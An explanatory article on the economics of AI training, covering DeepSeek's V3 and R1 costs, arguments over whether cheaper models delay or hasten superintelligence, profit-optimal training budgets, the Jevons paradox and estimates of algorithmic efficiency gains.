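# Cheaper AI models, the economics of larger training runs, and forecasts of superintelligence

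## Why laboratories build larger models, and the argument from cheap ones

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict and produce language. The most capable ones also write software, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese firm DeepSeek build them, and over the past decade much of the improvement has come from using more computing power for each new model. Over the same period, the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability has fallen steeply. Some people expect this fall to ruin the business of building ever-larger models and so delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Others expect it to bring superintelligence sooner.

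### Training and running a model

A model consists of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Its input and output text is divided into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to improve its prediction of the token that actually follows. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Developers track progress using the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

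Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts problems, something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a simple version. For each question their model wrote 16 answers. A mathematical answer earned a reward if its final result was correct, and a program earned one if it passed a set of tests. The training procedure then gave answer *i* an "advantage" relative to the other answers to the same question:

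A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This process included no worked examples of reasoning, yet this model's average score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

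Inference means running a trained model, and providers usually price it per million tokens. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP in a training run, which here means all the computation that produces one model, including reinforcement learning. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek's model V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets 2.9 × 10^24 with a somewhat different formula.

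### Why more compute came to mean better models

Laboratories had evidence that larger runs would work. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by researchers then mostly at OpenAI, found that performance improved smoothly with model size, data and compute, with trends that spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by roughly the same proportion. This was commercially valuable because a company could extrapolate from small, cheap runs before committing money to a large one.

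Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* uses invented numbers to illustrate how capability rises with training spending. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and was among the OpenAI researchers who first documented these scaling curves. Economists would call the capability added by a further multiple of compute the returns to scale.

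Better methods lower the cost of reaching every level of capability. If a new technique doubles algorithmic efficiency, so that a given capability needs half as much training compute, the 40% model costs $5 million and the 60% model $50 million. Researchers often combine growth in computing operations and in algorithmic efficiency into a single measure called effective compute. Ten times the operations, with methods twice as efficient as in the base year, make twenty times the effective compute. A follower can use an efficiency gain to reproduce last year's model for less, while a leader can use it to build a stronger model for the same money.

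### The business case

The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, spends heavily before it sells anything. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (ChinaTechNews, 2026; first published in Vox) reports that pretraining alone can now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Months of reinforcement learning and tutoring by hired experts follow, and the model relies on tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, data centres and power plants. Commitments have since grown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's at roughly $800 billion of computing power, which has to serve customers as well as train models.

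Investors finance larger models for two reasons. The market for a machine that can do white-collar work is large, and the expense of training one keeps competitors out. Investors call such a barrier a moat. A start-up may be able to afford a modest model, but few people will lend it the money to match the best.

The reasoning fits into one line. Let F be the cost of the run, m the extra profit per month that the developer earns because no rival has anything as good, and T the number of months until a rival does. The run pays for itself if m × T is greater than F. A $1 billion run that earns an extra $100 million a month needs a lead of ten months. If a rival draws level after five, the developer has recovered half its money, and from then on competition pushes the price down towards the cost of inference. (The sum leaves out whatever the developer learned from the run and can use again in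 the next.)

In *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, Thomaaas (2026) describes the old worry about these companies, which is that if a laboratory stopped training better models, its competitors would catch up, undercut it and take its customers. Each company therefore has a reason to keep training even when the industry's overall returns are poor.

### DeepSeek, December 2024 to January 2025

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reported performance comparable to the leading closed models of the time, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave a training cost of $5.576 million, a figure that became famous.

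DeepSeek calculated that sum by multiplying 2.788 million H800 chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The H800 is a less capable Nvidia chip that the company could use in China. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, on a cluster of 2,048 chips, in less than two months. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000, and the remaining training took only 5,000. The hours are plausible, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predicted about 2.5 million using ordinary scaling formulas and only the size of the model and its training data.

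More importantly, the figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, as the company itself stated. Because it covers only chip rental for one run, it also excludes salaries and the rest of the company's chips. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, worth about $1 billion, or about 180 times the advertised cost of V3. DeepSeek is not unusual in spending on more than the final run. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that most of the compute that AI companies buy goes to experiments. Commentators who compared DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions spent by its American rivals were comparing one training run with entire company budgets.

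V3 was still cheap on a like-for-like comparison. Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and he argues that V3 was merely on trend. The cost of a given ability had been falling about fourfold a year, V3 came most of a year after the American models, and it was weaker than they were by perhaps a factor of two in compute, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips, but Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* also treats V3 as one more instance of a long trend. It notes that V3 equalled or beat Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, with about a tenth of the compute. Meta had released that model only five months earlier, and Epoch AI estimates the trend in pretraining at a factor of three a year, so DeepSeek was probably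 somewhat ahead of the trend and Llama was probably fairly easy to beat.

R1 followed in January 2025. It was V3's base model with a large dose of reinforcement learning, and its rival was o1, the first model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before it answers. Guo and colleagues published these scores, taking o1's from OpenAI's own reports:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), % | 79.8 | 79.2 |
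| Codeforces (competitive programming), rating | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science), % | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), % | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider (editing code in several languages), % | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts), % | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 caught up on tasks where a program can check the answer, but still lagged on those that need broad knowledge. It could not use a search engine or a calculator, and it sometimes reasoned at great length about easy questions. Turning V3's base model into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rental rate, about a twentieth of V3's cost. Amodei attributes the low cost to timing. Reinforcement learning of this kind was new, every company was spending little on it, and early gains are cheap for anyone who already has a strong pretrained model. He expected this opportunity to disappear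 as spending rose.

The public reacted late and suddenly. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and the company was advertising R1 as 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than o1. That day the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, fell by just under 17%. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) reported that the fall erased $593 billion of market value, more than twice the previous record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. Nvidia's value had risen by nearly $3 trillion in the preceding three years, according to *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap as Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025). An index of semiconductor shares fell 9.2%, and the power company Vistra, which investors had bought because they expected data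 centres to need a lot of electricity, fell 28.3%.

The economist Brian Jacobsen told Carew and colleagues that investors were selling because, if DeepSeek really had a better product, the world might need fewer chips, power stations and large data centres. A portfolio manager whose firm held almost a million Nvidia shares called the fall an overreaction, and Amodei called it baffling. A share price reflects what investors feared on a given day and is weak evidence of how many chips anyone went on to buy. But people still make the argument behind that fear.

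### The argument in five premises

Different writers defend different parts of it. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. A given capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the training compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Researchers call this catch-up progress.

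2. Each further multiple of training compute buys less. If every tenfold increase removes the same proportion of the remaining loss, it removes a smaller absolute amount each time, and costs ten times as much.

3. Followers copy a leader's capability cheaply. They read its publications, hire its staff, or train their own models on the outputs of its models, which is distillation. After o1 appeared, several laboratories had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI puts R1's training at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1.

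4. Most customers do not need the strongest model. Miessler (2026), in *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap*, guesses that ordinary models suffice for 95% of real use, such as summaries, emails and the extraction of data. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, recalls that in the 1960s, after years of ever-faster airliners, Boeing put its main effort into a supersonic one and treated the 747 as a sideline. The supersonic airliner never flew, and passengers still cross oceans at about the speed of the 747.

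5. So larger runs stop paying for themselves, and the money for them dries up.

The conclusion is that superintelligence, which on most forecasts requires much larger runs than today's, arrives later than those forecasts say.

The fifth step needs numbers. Copying shortens T, the months of lead. Weaker returns to compute and easily satisfied customers reduce m, the monthly profit from having the best model, while F, the cost of the run, goes up. If these changes are moderate, m × T can still exceed F. A four-month lead is short, but it is enough if the customers who want the best model will pay heavily for it. The 95% of uses that Miessler sets aside might bring in far less than 95% of the revenue. Thomaaas argues that laboratories end up competing on price *if* progress slows, because a leader that keeps improving always has something its imitators have not yet copied.

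The last step of the argument, that scarce money would delay superintelligence, rests on two assumptions that its proponents seldom state. The first is that only investors would fund larger training runs, although a government might finance one that investors wouldn't. The second is that progress depends on larger runs. If researchers, or AI systems doing research, can find better algorithms with the chips they already have, a shortage of capital would delay superintelligence by less than the argument implies.

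### The opposite inference

If every level of ability takes less compute to train, including levels that nobody has reached yet, a laboratory with a fixed budget can reach those new levels sooner. With $100 million and a technique that doubles efficiency, it can train a model that would otherwise have cost $200 million.

Amodei goes further and argues that efficiency gains lead companies to spend more on training. He thinks a more intelligent system is so valuable that they reinvest everything they save and add to it. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, that many firms would soon produce models of DeepSeek's quality very cheaply, while several of them, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more on stronger ones. In the essay, he expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to cost at least tens of billions of dollars.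 He thought DeepSeek did not change that forecast because it already assumed falling costs.

Other defenders of heavy spending, among them Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, appealed to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises its total consumption. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion but distrusts the analogy, since most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces consumption. It argues instead that distillation mostly widens access to existing abilities, while the improvements in V3's architecture should also work in the very largest runs and so raise the expected reward for attempting one. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, offers some support on the demand side, reporting that total spending on AI was rising in September 2026 during a price war.

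Both inferences start from the same fall in cost, but according to Epoch AI they disagree about whether AI is close to being a finished product. If models stall at roughly the level of a good chatbot, then once everyone has one, further efficiency just makes chatbots cheaper and spending on compute declines. If larger models can take over whole jobs, their market will be many times the size of today's. The history of computing has precedents for both outcomes. As the price of computation collapsed in the second half of the twentieth century, the share of GDP spent on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. After the dot-com crash, the price kept falling and the share fell too.

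## How an efficiency gain changes the most profitable size of a training run

An efficiency gain can lead a developer to spend less on training, because the model it had planned is now cheaper, or to spend more, because each dollar buys more capability. So the argument's first premise, that a given capability keeps getting cheaper to reach, does not determine whether training runs will shrink or grow. That depends on what customers will pay for, and a simple model of a developer's profit shows how.

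### The most profitable run

Let C be training compute, p the price of a unit of compute, and A algorithmic efficiency, so that AC is effective compute. Suppose that a model's revenue over its life, after the cost of serving customers, is

R = R0 × (AC)^b

R0 stands for the size of the market. The exponent b measures how strongly revenue responds to effective compute: if b is 0.3, 10% more effective compute brings in about 3% more revenue. For any b between 0 and 1, revenue keeps rising with compute, but more slowly than the training bill. The developer's profit is

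R0 × (AC)^b − pC

It pays to add compute until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs. Differentiating with respect to C and setting the result to zero gives b × R0 × A^b × C^(b−1) = p. Multiplying both sides by C then gives

pC = bR

With b = 0.3, the developer should spend 30% of expected revenue on training. Solving for C shows how the best spending changes with efficiency:

pC = (b × R0)^(1/(1−b)) × (A/p)^(b/(1−b))

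Spending therefore grows as A^(b/(1−b)). Cheaper chips have the same effect on spending as better algorithms, because only the ratio A/p matters.

Suppose the best run used to cost $300 million and earn $1 billion, and then efficiency improves sixfold. The developer could respond in several ways:

| Choice | Training cost | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | $300 million | $1.00 billion | $0.70 billion |
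| Build the same model | $50 million | $1.00 billion | $0.95 billion |
| Keep the same budget | $300 million | $1.71 billion | $1.41 billion |
| Choose the most profitable run | $647 million | $2.16 billion | $1.51 billion |

The most profitable run costs about 2.2 times as much as before. But a developer gets most of the benefit of the efficiency gain without raising its budget, and more than doubling the budget adds only 7% to profit. A developer with nervous investors could keep its spending the same and give up little profit.

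The exponent b/(1−b) is positive for every b between 0 and 1, so in this model an efficiency gain always increases the most profitable level of spending. Diminishing returns (the argument's second premise) only make the increase smaller. A sixfold gain multiplies the most profitable spending by 6 if b is 0.5, but by only 1.2 if b is 0.1. As b approaches 1, the most profitable run grows without limit, and the developer spends whatever it can raise. Amodei's claim that companies reinvest everything they save fits a value of b close to 1.

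### Three kinds of demand

Spending rises in that example because customers pay more for every improvement. Suppose instead that they want a program that extracts figures from invoices, and would pay nothing more for one that can also prove theorems. Revenue then stops rising once effective compute reaches some level K. The cheapest run that reaches K costs pK/A, so a sixfold efficiency gain cuts the cost from $300 million to $50 million, and the developer keeps the difference.

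Customers might also care only about which model is better. Let two developers share a market worth a fixed sum V, with the first one's share equal to

(A1C1)^r / ((A1C1)^r + (A2C2)^r)

where r measures how far a lead in effective compute tilts the market. If the two are equally efficient, each does best to spend rV/4, which is $300 million if V is $2 billion and r is 0.6. A gain that both receive cancels out of the ratio, and spending stays where it was. If one developer keeps a sixfold gain to itself, it takes about three quarters of the market and both cut their spending to about $230 million, because an extra dollar changes less in a lopsided contest.

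*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analyses a richer contest of this kind, in which a developer's payoff is its win rate against rivals minus the cost of its investment. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a shared efficiency gain cancels out there too, because the difference in capability between two developers depends only on the ratio of their effective compute, which the gain leaves unchanged.

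After a sixfold gain, the three kinds of demand give these results:

| What customers pay for | Spending on the run | Effective compute of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Every improvement (b = 0.3) | 2.2 times | 13 times |
| One fixed capability | one sixth | unchanged |
| Being ahead of rivals who gain equally | unchanged | 6 times |

The figures are illustrative, but the right-hand column matters more for forecasts of superintelligence than the middle one. Developers in a contest spend no more than before but train models with six times the effective compute. Progress stops only if customers want one fixed capability.

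Observing what customers buy could in principle distinguish these cases. If customers pay for every improvement, each stronger generation should bring in new revenue, for instance by doing work that people used to do. If they want a fixed capability, they should stay with an old model when a better one appears at a higher price. In a pure contest, a model should lose its revenue when a rival overtakes it, while the total market stays the same size. Usage shares alone are not enough to distinguish all three. Raman and colleagues find that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, about 70% of the traffic they could match went to models close to the top of a public ranking. That counts against a simple fixed target but is consistent with either of the other two cases.

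Real customers differ in the quality they need. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) assumes that each customer has a minimum quality, below which the product is useless to them and above which they will pay. Each customer therefore wants a fixed capability, but across a large population whose minimums lie all along the scale, demand follows a smooth curve, and every improvement brings in a few more buyers. Assessing the fourth premise, that most customers do not need the strongest model, then requires estimating how many potential customers still find today's best models inadequate and how much they would pay.

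Hao and Merrill also let the developer choose the number of parameters and the number of training tokens separately, and they include the cost of inference. As chips become cheaper, the upper limit on profitable training spending rises if compute is the constraint, but falls if the supply of training text is. They treat parameters and tokens as perfect complements, so once the text runs out, a bigger model is no better. The number of operations is then fixed, so cheaper operations only reduce the bill. The most profitable spending is proportional to D²/E, where D is the amount of text and E is the number of operations a dollar buys. A shortage of data can therefore shrink training budgets even when customers would pay for a better model, unless researchers find ways to learn more from each token.

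The paper concludes that companies are probably overspending, but it compares a limit on growth in dollars with growth in operations. If the price customers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality, which is the paper's default assumption, profitable spending can grow at most 4.11-fold a year. The paper compares this limit with fivefold annual growth in training compute, which is measured in operations. By its own figures, operations per dollar grow 1.37-fold a year, so fivefold growth in operations means about 3.65-fold growth in spending, which is within the limit. This does not show that the spending is profitable, since 4.11 is only an upper bound and the paper's model assumes a developer with no competitors.

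### Jevons and coal

The Jevons paradox, which Nadella and others cite in defence of AI spending, comes from the economist William Stanley Jevons's argument in the 1860s that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's coal use. In *The Coal Question*, he called the hope that they would make a limited supply last longer "wholly a confusion of ideas". An industry's coal use is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each burns. If blast furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital, the price of iron falls, and people buy more of it. Eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improved ones save.

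Jevons's best example was Scottish iron. The coal needed per ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds, yet the industry's total coal use rose tenfold, which implies that output grew more than thirtyfold. Some of that growth would presumably have happened anyway, because railways and iron ships were increasing demand. He also pointed out that Savery's early steam engine needed so much coal that hardly anyone could afford to run it, so it added little or nothing to total coal use. Similarly, if a training run would cost more than it could earn, nobody spends anything on it until efficiency gains lower the cost enough.

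The paradox holds only if buyers respond strongly enough to price. Suppose better furnaces cut the coal needed per ton of iron by a factor A, and the price of iron falls by the same factor. If a 1% fall in price raises sales by e%, sales are multiplied by A^e and total coal use by A^(e−1). Coal use therefore rises if e, the price elasticity of demand, is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. With a sixfold gain, an elasticity of 1.5 multiplies total coal use by about 2.4, while an elasticity of 0.5 cuts it to about 40% of its original level. In practice, coal is only part of the cost of iron, so the price falls proportionally less than the coal needed per ton, and demand has to be more elastic for total coal use to rise.

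In the profit model above, effective compute costs p/A per unit, and the elasticity of demand for it is 1/(1−b), which is greater than 1 for every b between 0 and 1. The revenue formula therefore builds in the Jevons paradox, so its result is not evidence that the AI industry behaves that way. Jevons made an exception for household coal, about a third of the total, because he thought most of the coal saved there would stay in the ground.

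*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies the same condition to the price of inference to determine whether total spending rises when the price per token falls. In the paper's account, demand might be very elastic because companies adopt more elaborate software agents when tokens become cheaper, and these agents use more tokens for each job.

The claim that cheaper AI increases total use is about running models, and it can be true even if the largest training runs stop growing. In Jevons's account, cheap iron led to more furnaces, which did not have to be larger. Cheap AI could similarly fill data centres with small models doing routine work. That would benefit chip sellers but do little to finance a larger training run.

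### Who gains from an efficiency improvement

So far the developer has been a single company or one of two equals. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) consider what happens when some developers have much more money than others. Better algorithms and cheaper chips shift the curve that relates a model's performance to the money invested in training it, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that any given budget, including the richest developer's, achieves higher performance.

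They then describe how a new ability spreads. The largest investors get it first, companies with moderate budgets get it after further efficiency gains, and individuals get it last. By the time an individual can afford it, the leaders have moved on to something better. The third premise, that followers catch up with any given capability cheaply, can therefore be true even if the leaders always stay ahead.

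This happens only if better performance remains valuable. Pilz and colleagues also make three simplifying assumptions: everyone's investment stays constant, everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and developers have only the models they train themselves.

Relaxing the first two mostly helps the leaders. Their budgets have grown faster than other people's, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. They also discover many improvements themselves and have become reluctant to publish them. And some improvements are worth more to whoever has the most chips. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish innovations that work at every scale from those that give disproportionate benefits at high compute. (How large the gains are, and who gets them, is the subject of the next section.)

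The assumption that developers can use only their own models is the most likely to fail. If a leading developer publishes a model's parameters, or someone steals them, lagging developers get the model's capabilities without paying to train it.

A performance ceiling would also end the lead. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field has little room to improve and everyone else catches up. Rapidly diminishing returns have a similar effect. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) calculate in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that they eventually shrink the leader's advantage in pretraining loss, even if its budget grows exponentially. Raman and colleagues report a similar narrowing on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, with the gap between the first and tenth models falling by 53% between July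 2024 and September 2026. However, votes on everyday questions may miss differences that show up in long or difficult tasks. Pilz and colleagues also note that a small lead can still be worth a lot where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in financial trading and lawsuits.

In the profit model, the performance effect raises A, while the access effect lowers R0, because a model of any given strength earns less once more rivals can match it. The most profitable level of spending varies as R0^(1/(1−b)), so with b at 0.3, a sixfold efficiency gain raises spending only if R0 falls by less than about 42%. Competition may lower b as well. *Power Couple?* (2026), which models AI developers alongside investment in renewable energy, finds that a second developer can make revenue respond less to capability. At b = 0.15, a developer would spend 15% of its revenue on training instead of 30%. Effective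 compute can still grow when spending falls. If b stayed at 0.3 and new rivals cut R0 in half, the sixfold gain would leave the best budget about a fifth smaller than before, but the model would have 4.8 times the effective compute.

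## How fast training efficiency improves, and for whom

The examples above used a sixfold gain in efficiency, which happens to match one published estimate of a year's progress. Other estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. All of them support the first premise, that a given capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. They differ so widely mainly because researchers measure different things. This matters to the argument because if efficiency rises quickly for companies that copy an existing model and slowly for the company that builds a new one, leads get shorter while new models stay expensive.

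### How researchers estimate it

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually collect models of different sizes and dates and fit an equation that relates capability to training compute and date. In its simplest form this is

capability = a + b × log10(C) + g × t

where C is training compute and t is the date in years. A tenfold increase in compute adds b points, and a year of better methods adds g points if compute stays the same. A developer who wants only last year's capability can therefore lower log10(C) by g/b, so the compute required falls by a factor of 10^(g/b) each year. If tenfold compute adds 10 points and a year adds 5, the factor is 10^0.5, or about 3.

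Compute has grown over time, which makes b and g hard to separate. Suppose the best models improve by 11 points a year while their compute grows fourfold. If tenfold compute is worth 10 points, the extra compute explains about 6 of the 11 and better methods the other 5, which again means a threefold efficiency gain. If tenfold compute is worth only 8 points, methods explain more than 6 of the 11, and the gain is sixfold. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

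The standard historical estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and concentrated on pretraining. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the total as 22,000-fold. It also cites Whitfill's argument that correcting for the link between a model's size and its measured efficiency could lower the estimate by about a factor of ten. For comparison, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

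In December 2025 Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with another difficulty, which is that tests wear out. An old model scores zero on a current mathematics test, and a current model gets almost everything right on an old one, so no single test covers a long period. They placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale by assuming that

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

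Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and α is how sharply a test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted all the capabilities and difficulties to 1,324 scores at once, without using dates or training compute. On the resulting scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. When they added training compute, they found that efficiency improved about sixfold a year. This figure is higher than the historical one, as expected, because test scores reflect reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

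Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, avoided the statistical problem by training the models themselves. They combined old and new training recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with old and new text collections, all publicly available and spanning 2019 to 2025. They trained models on these combinations with the same amounts of compute, up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 recipe and text to the 2025 versions improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Better text alone improved it 12-fold, and better recipes alone 3.7-fold.

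Their largest run used a ten-millionth of the compute in a run of 10^26 FLOP, and they note that many improvements may only help in larger runs. They left out reinforcement learning and had no access to laboratories' unpublished methods. They also think their measure undervalues changes to the model. Much of that work went into keeping very large runs from failing, which doesn't help small ones. Better text probably helps small models most, since they have little capacity to waste on bad text. Anyone can download the collections they tested, so followers can use that part of the progress. But most of these collections are selections from the same crawl of the web, and researchers can't keep filtering it indefinitely.

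*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of three- to fourfold improvement a year, including the 2024 historical one and Amodei's, match by coincidence. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the third, derived from falling prices, concerns the cost of running one.

### Matching an old model and building a better one

MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year is for catch-up progress. It combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute with the Intelligence Index, a composite test score from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each level of the index, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model had. The median slope across levels is a 16-fold fall in the compute needed each year, and an average using the author's subjective weights is about 60-fold. The author expected perhaps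 20-fold for the year ahead, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Critics objected that the result depends on a few models that used a great deal of compute for their capability, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When such a model is the first to reach a level, the trend line for required compute starts too high, and any ordinary model that follows looks like a breakthrough. The reply is that required compute also fell steeply where neither model appears, by 16 to 26 times a year at index scores of 30, 35 and 40. This supports the lower end of the range well but gives less support to 60.

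Other biases remain. Developers may tune later models more closely to the tests, and test questions leak into training text over time. Later models are also more likely to have had reinforcement learning that teaches them to reason at length. That is a real improvement, but laboratories can make the switch only once. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was equivalent to as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If all of that gain fell within the two years MIRI studied, it would account for about 3.2-fold a year, and removing it would reduce a 16-fold annual rate to about fivefold.

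Unlike catch-up progress, frontier progress is about how much stronger the models from the largest runs become when methods improve. In the simple equation above, the two rates are equal because a year of better methods saves the same proportion of compute at every level.

In practice, training efficiency can improve at very different rates for leaders and followers. A follower knows that the target is reachable, can train on the leader's outputs, and can choose text and exercises that suit a small model. A leader working on a capability that no model has yet has none of these advantages. Conversely, a technique that stops a run on 100,000 chips from breaking down is valuable to a leader but useless to a developer with a hundred chips.

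The catch-up rate largely determines T, the months of lead in the condition that m × T must exceed F. If a follower's compute stays at a fixed fraction of what the leader used, it draws level once better methods have made up the difference:

| Catch-up rate per year | Follower has one tenth of the compute | Follower has one hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months |
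| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

The $1 billion run in the earlier example needed a ten-month lead to pay for itself. Against a rival with a tenth of the compute, it makes money if the catch-up rate is sixfold, breaks even at 16-fold and loses money at 60-fold. Researchers' estimates of the rate differ so much that the run could be a sound investment or a bad one. A richer rival, or one that obtained the leader's parameters, would catch up sooner than the table shows.

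### Gains that grow with the size of the run

All the rates so far treat an improvement as saving the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing the Transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that underlies today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time.

They began with a small Transformer and removed its later refinements, such as better ways of encoding word order. Most of these had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the move from the LSTM, together gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding other researchers' estimates for better text, better ways of dividing it into tokens and mixture-of-experts designs raised the total to about 76-fold, compared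 with the historical estimate of 22,000-fold that they were trying to explain.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target for pretraining loss, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. They extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model. At that scale, the move to early Transformers improves efficiency 352-fold. A better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of text, which also matters more in larger runs, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, within a factor of 6.5 of the historical estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that help more in larger runs account for 88% of the total.

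The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. A small error in the slope would change it a lot. The finding that the gap widens is more reliable than any estimate of its size.

An efficiency gain that grows with scale has no single annual rate. If laboratories keep training larger mixture-of-experts Transformers but discover nothing new, their measured efficiency relative to the LSTM still rises by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Their efficiency stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so growth measured against that baseline is zero. Extrapolating the 63% would predict progress that requires no new discoveries and gives no laboratory an advantage over current methods.

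Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how the same effect biases a company's estimate of its own efficiency gains. In 2025 the company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP, and in 2026 it uses new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a 3.3-fold gain. To measure the gain from the new methods without more compute, it should have tested them at 10^25 FLOP, where the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to get the same result, a 2.5-fold gain. The bias is small because the company's compute grew only threefold between measurements, whereas compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over the decade that the historical studies cover.

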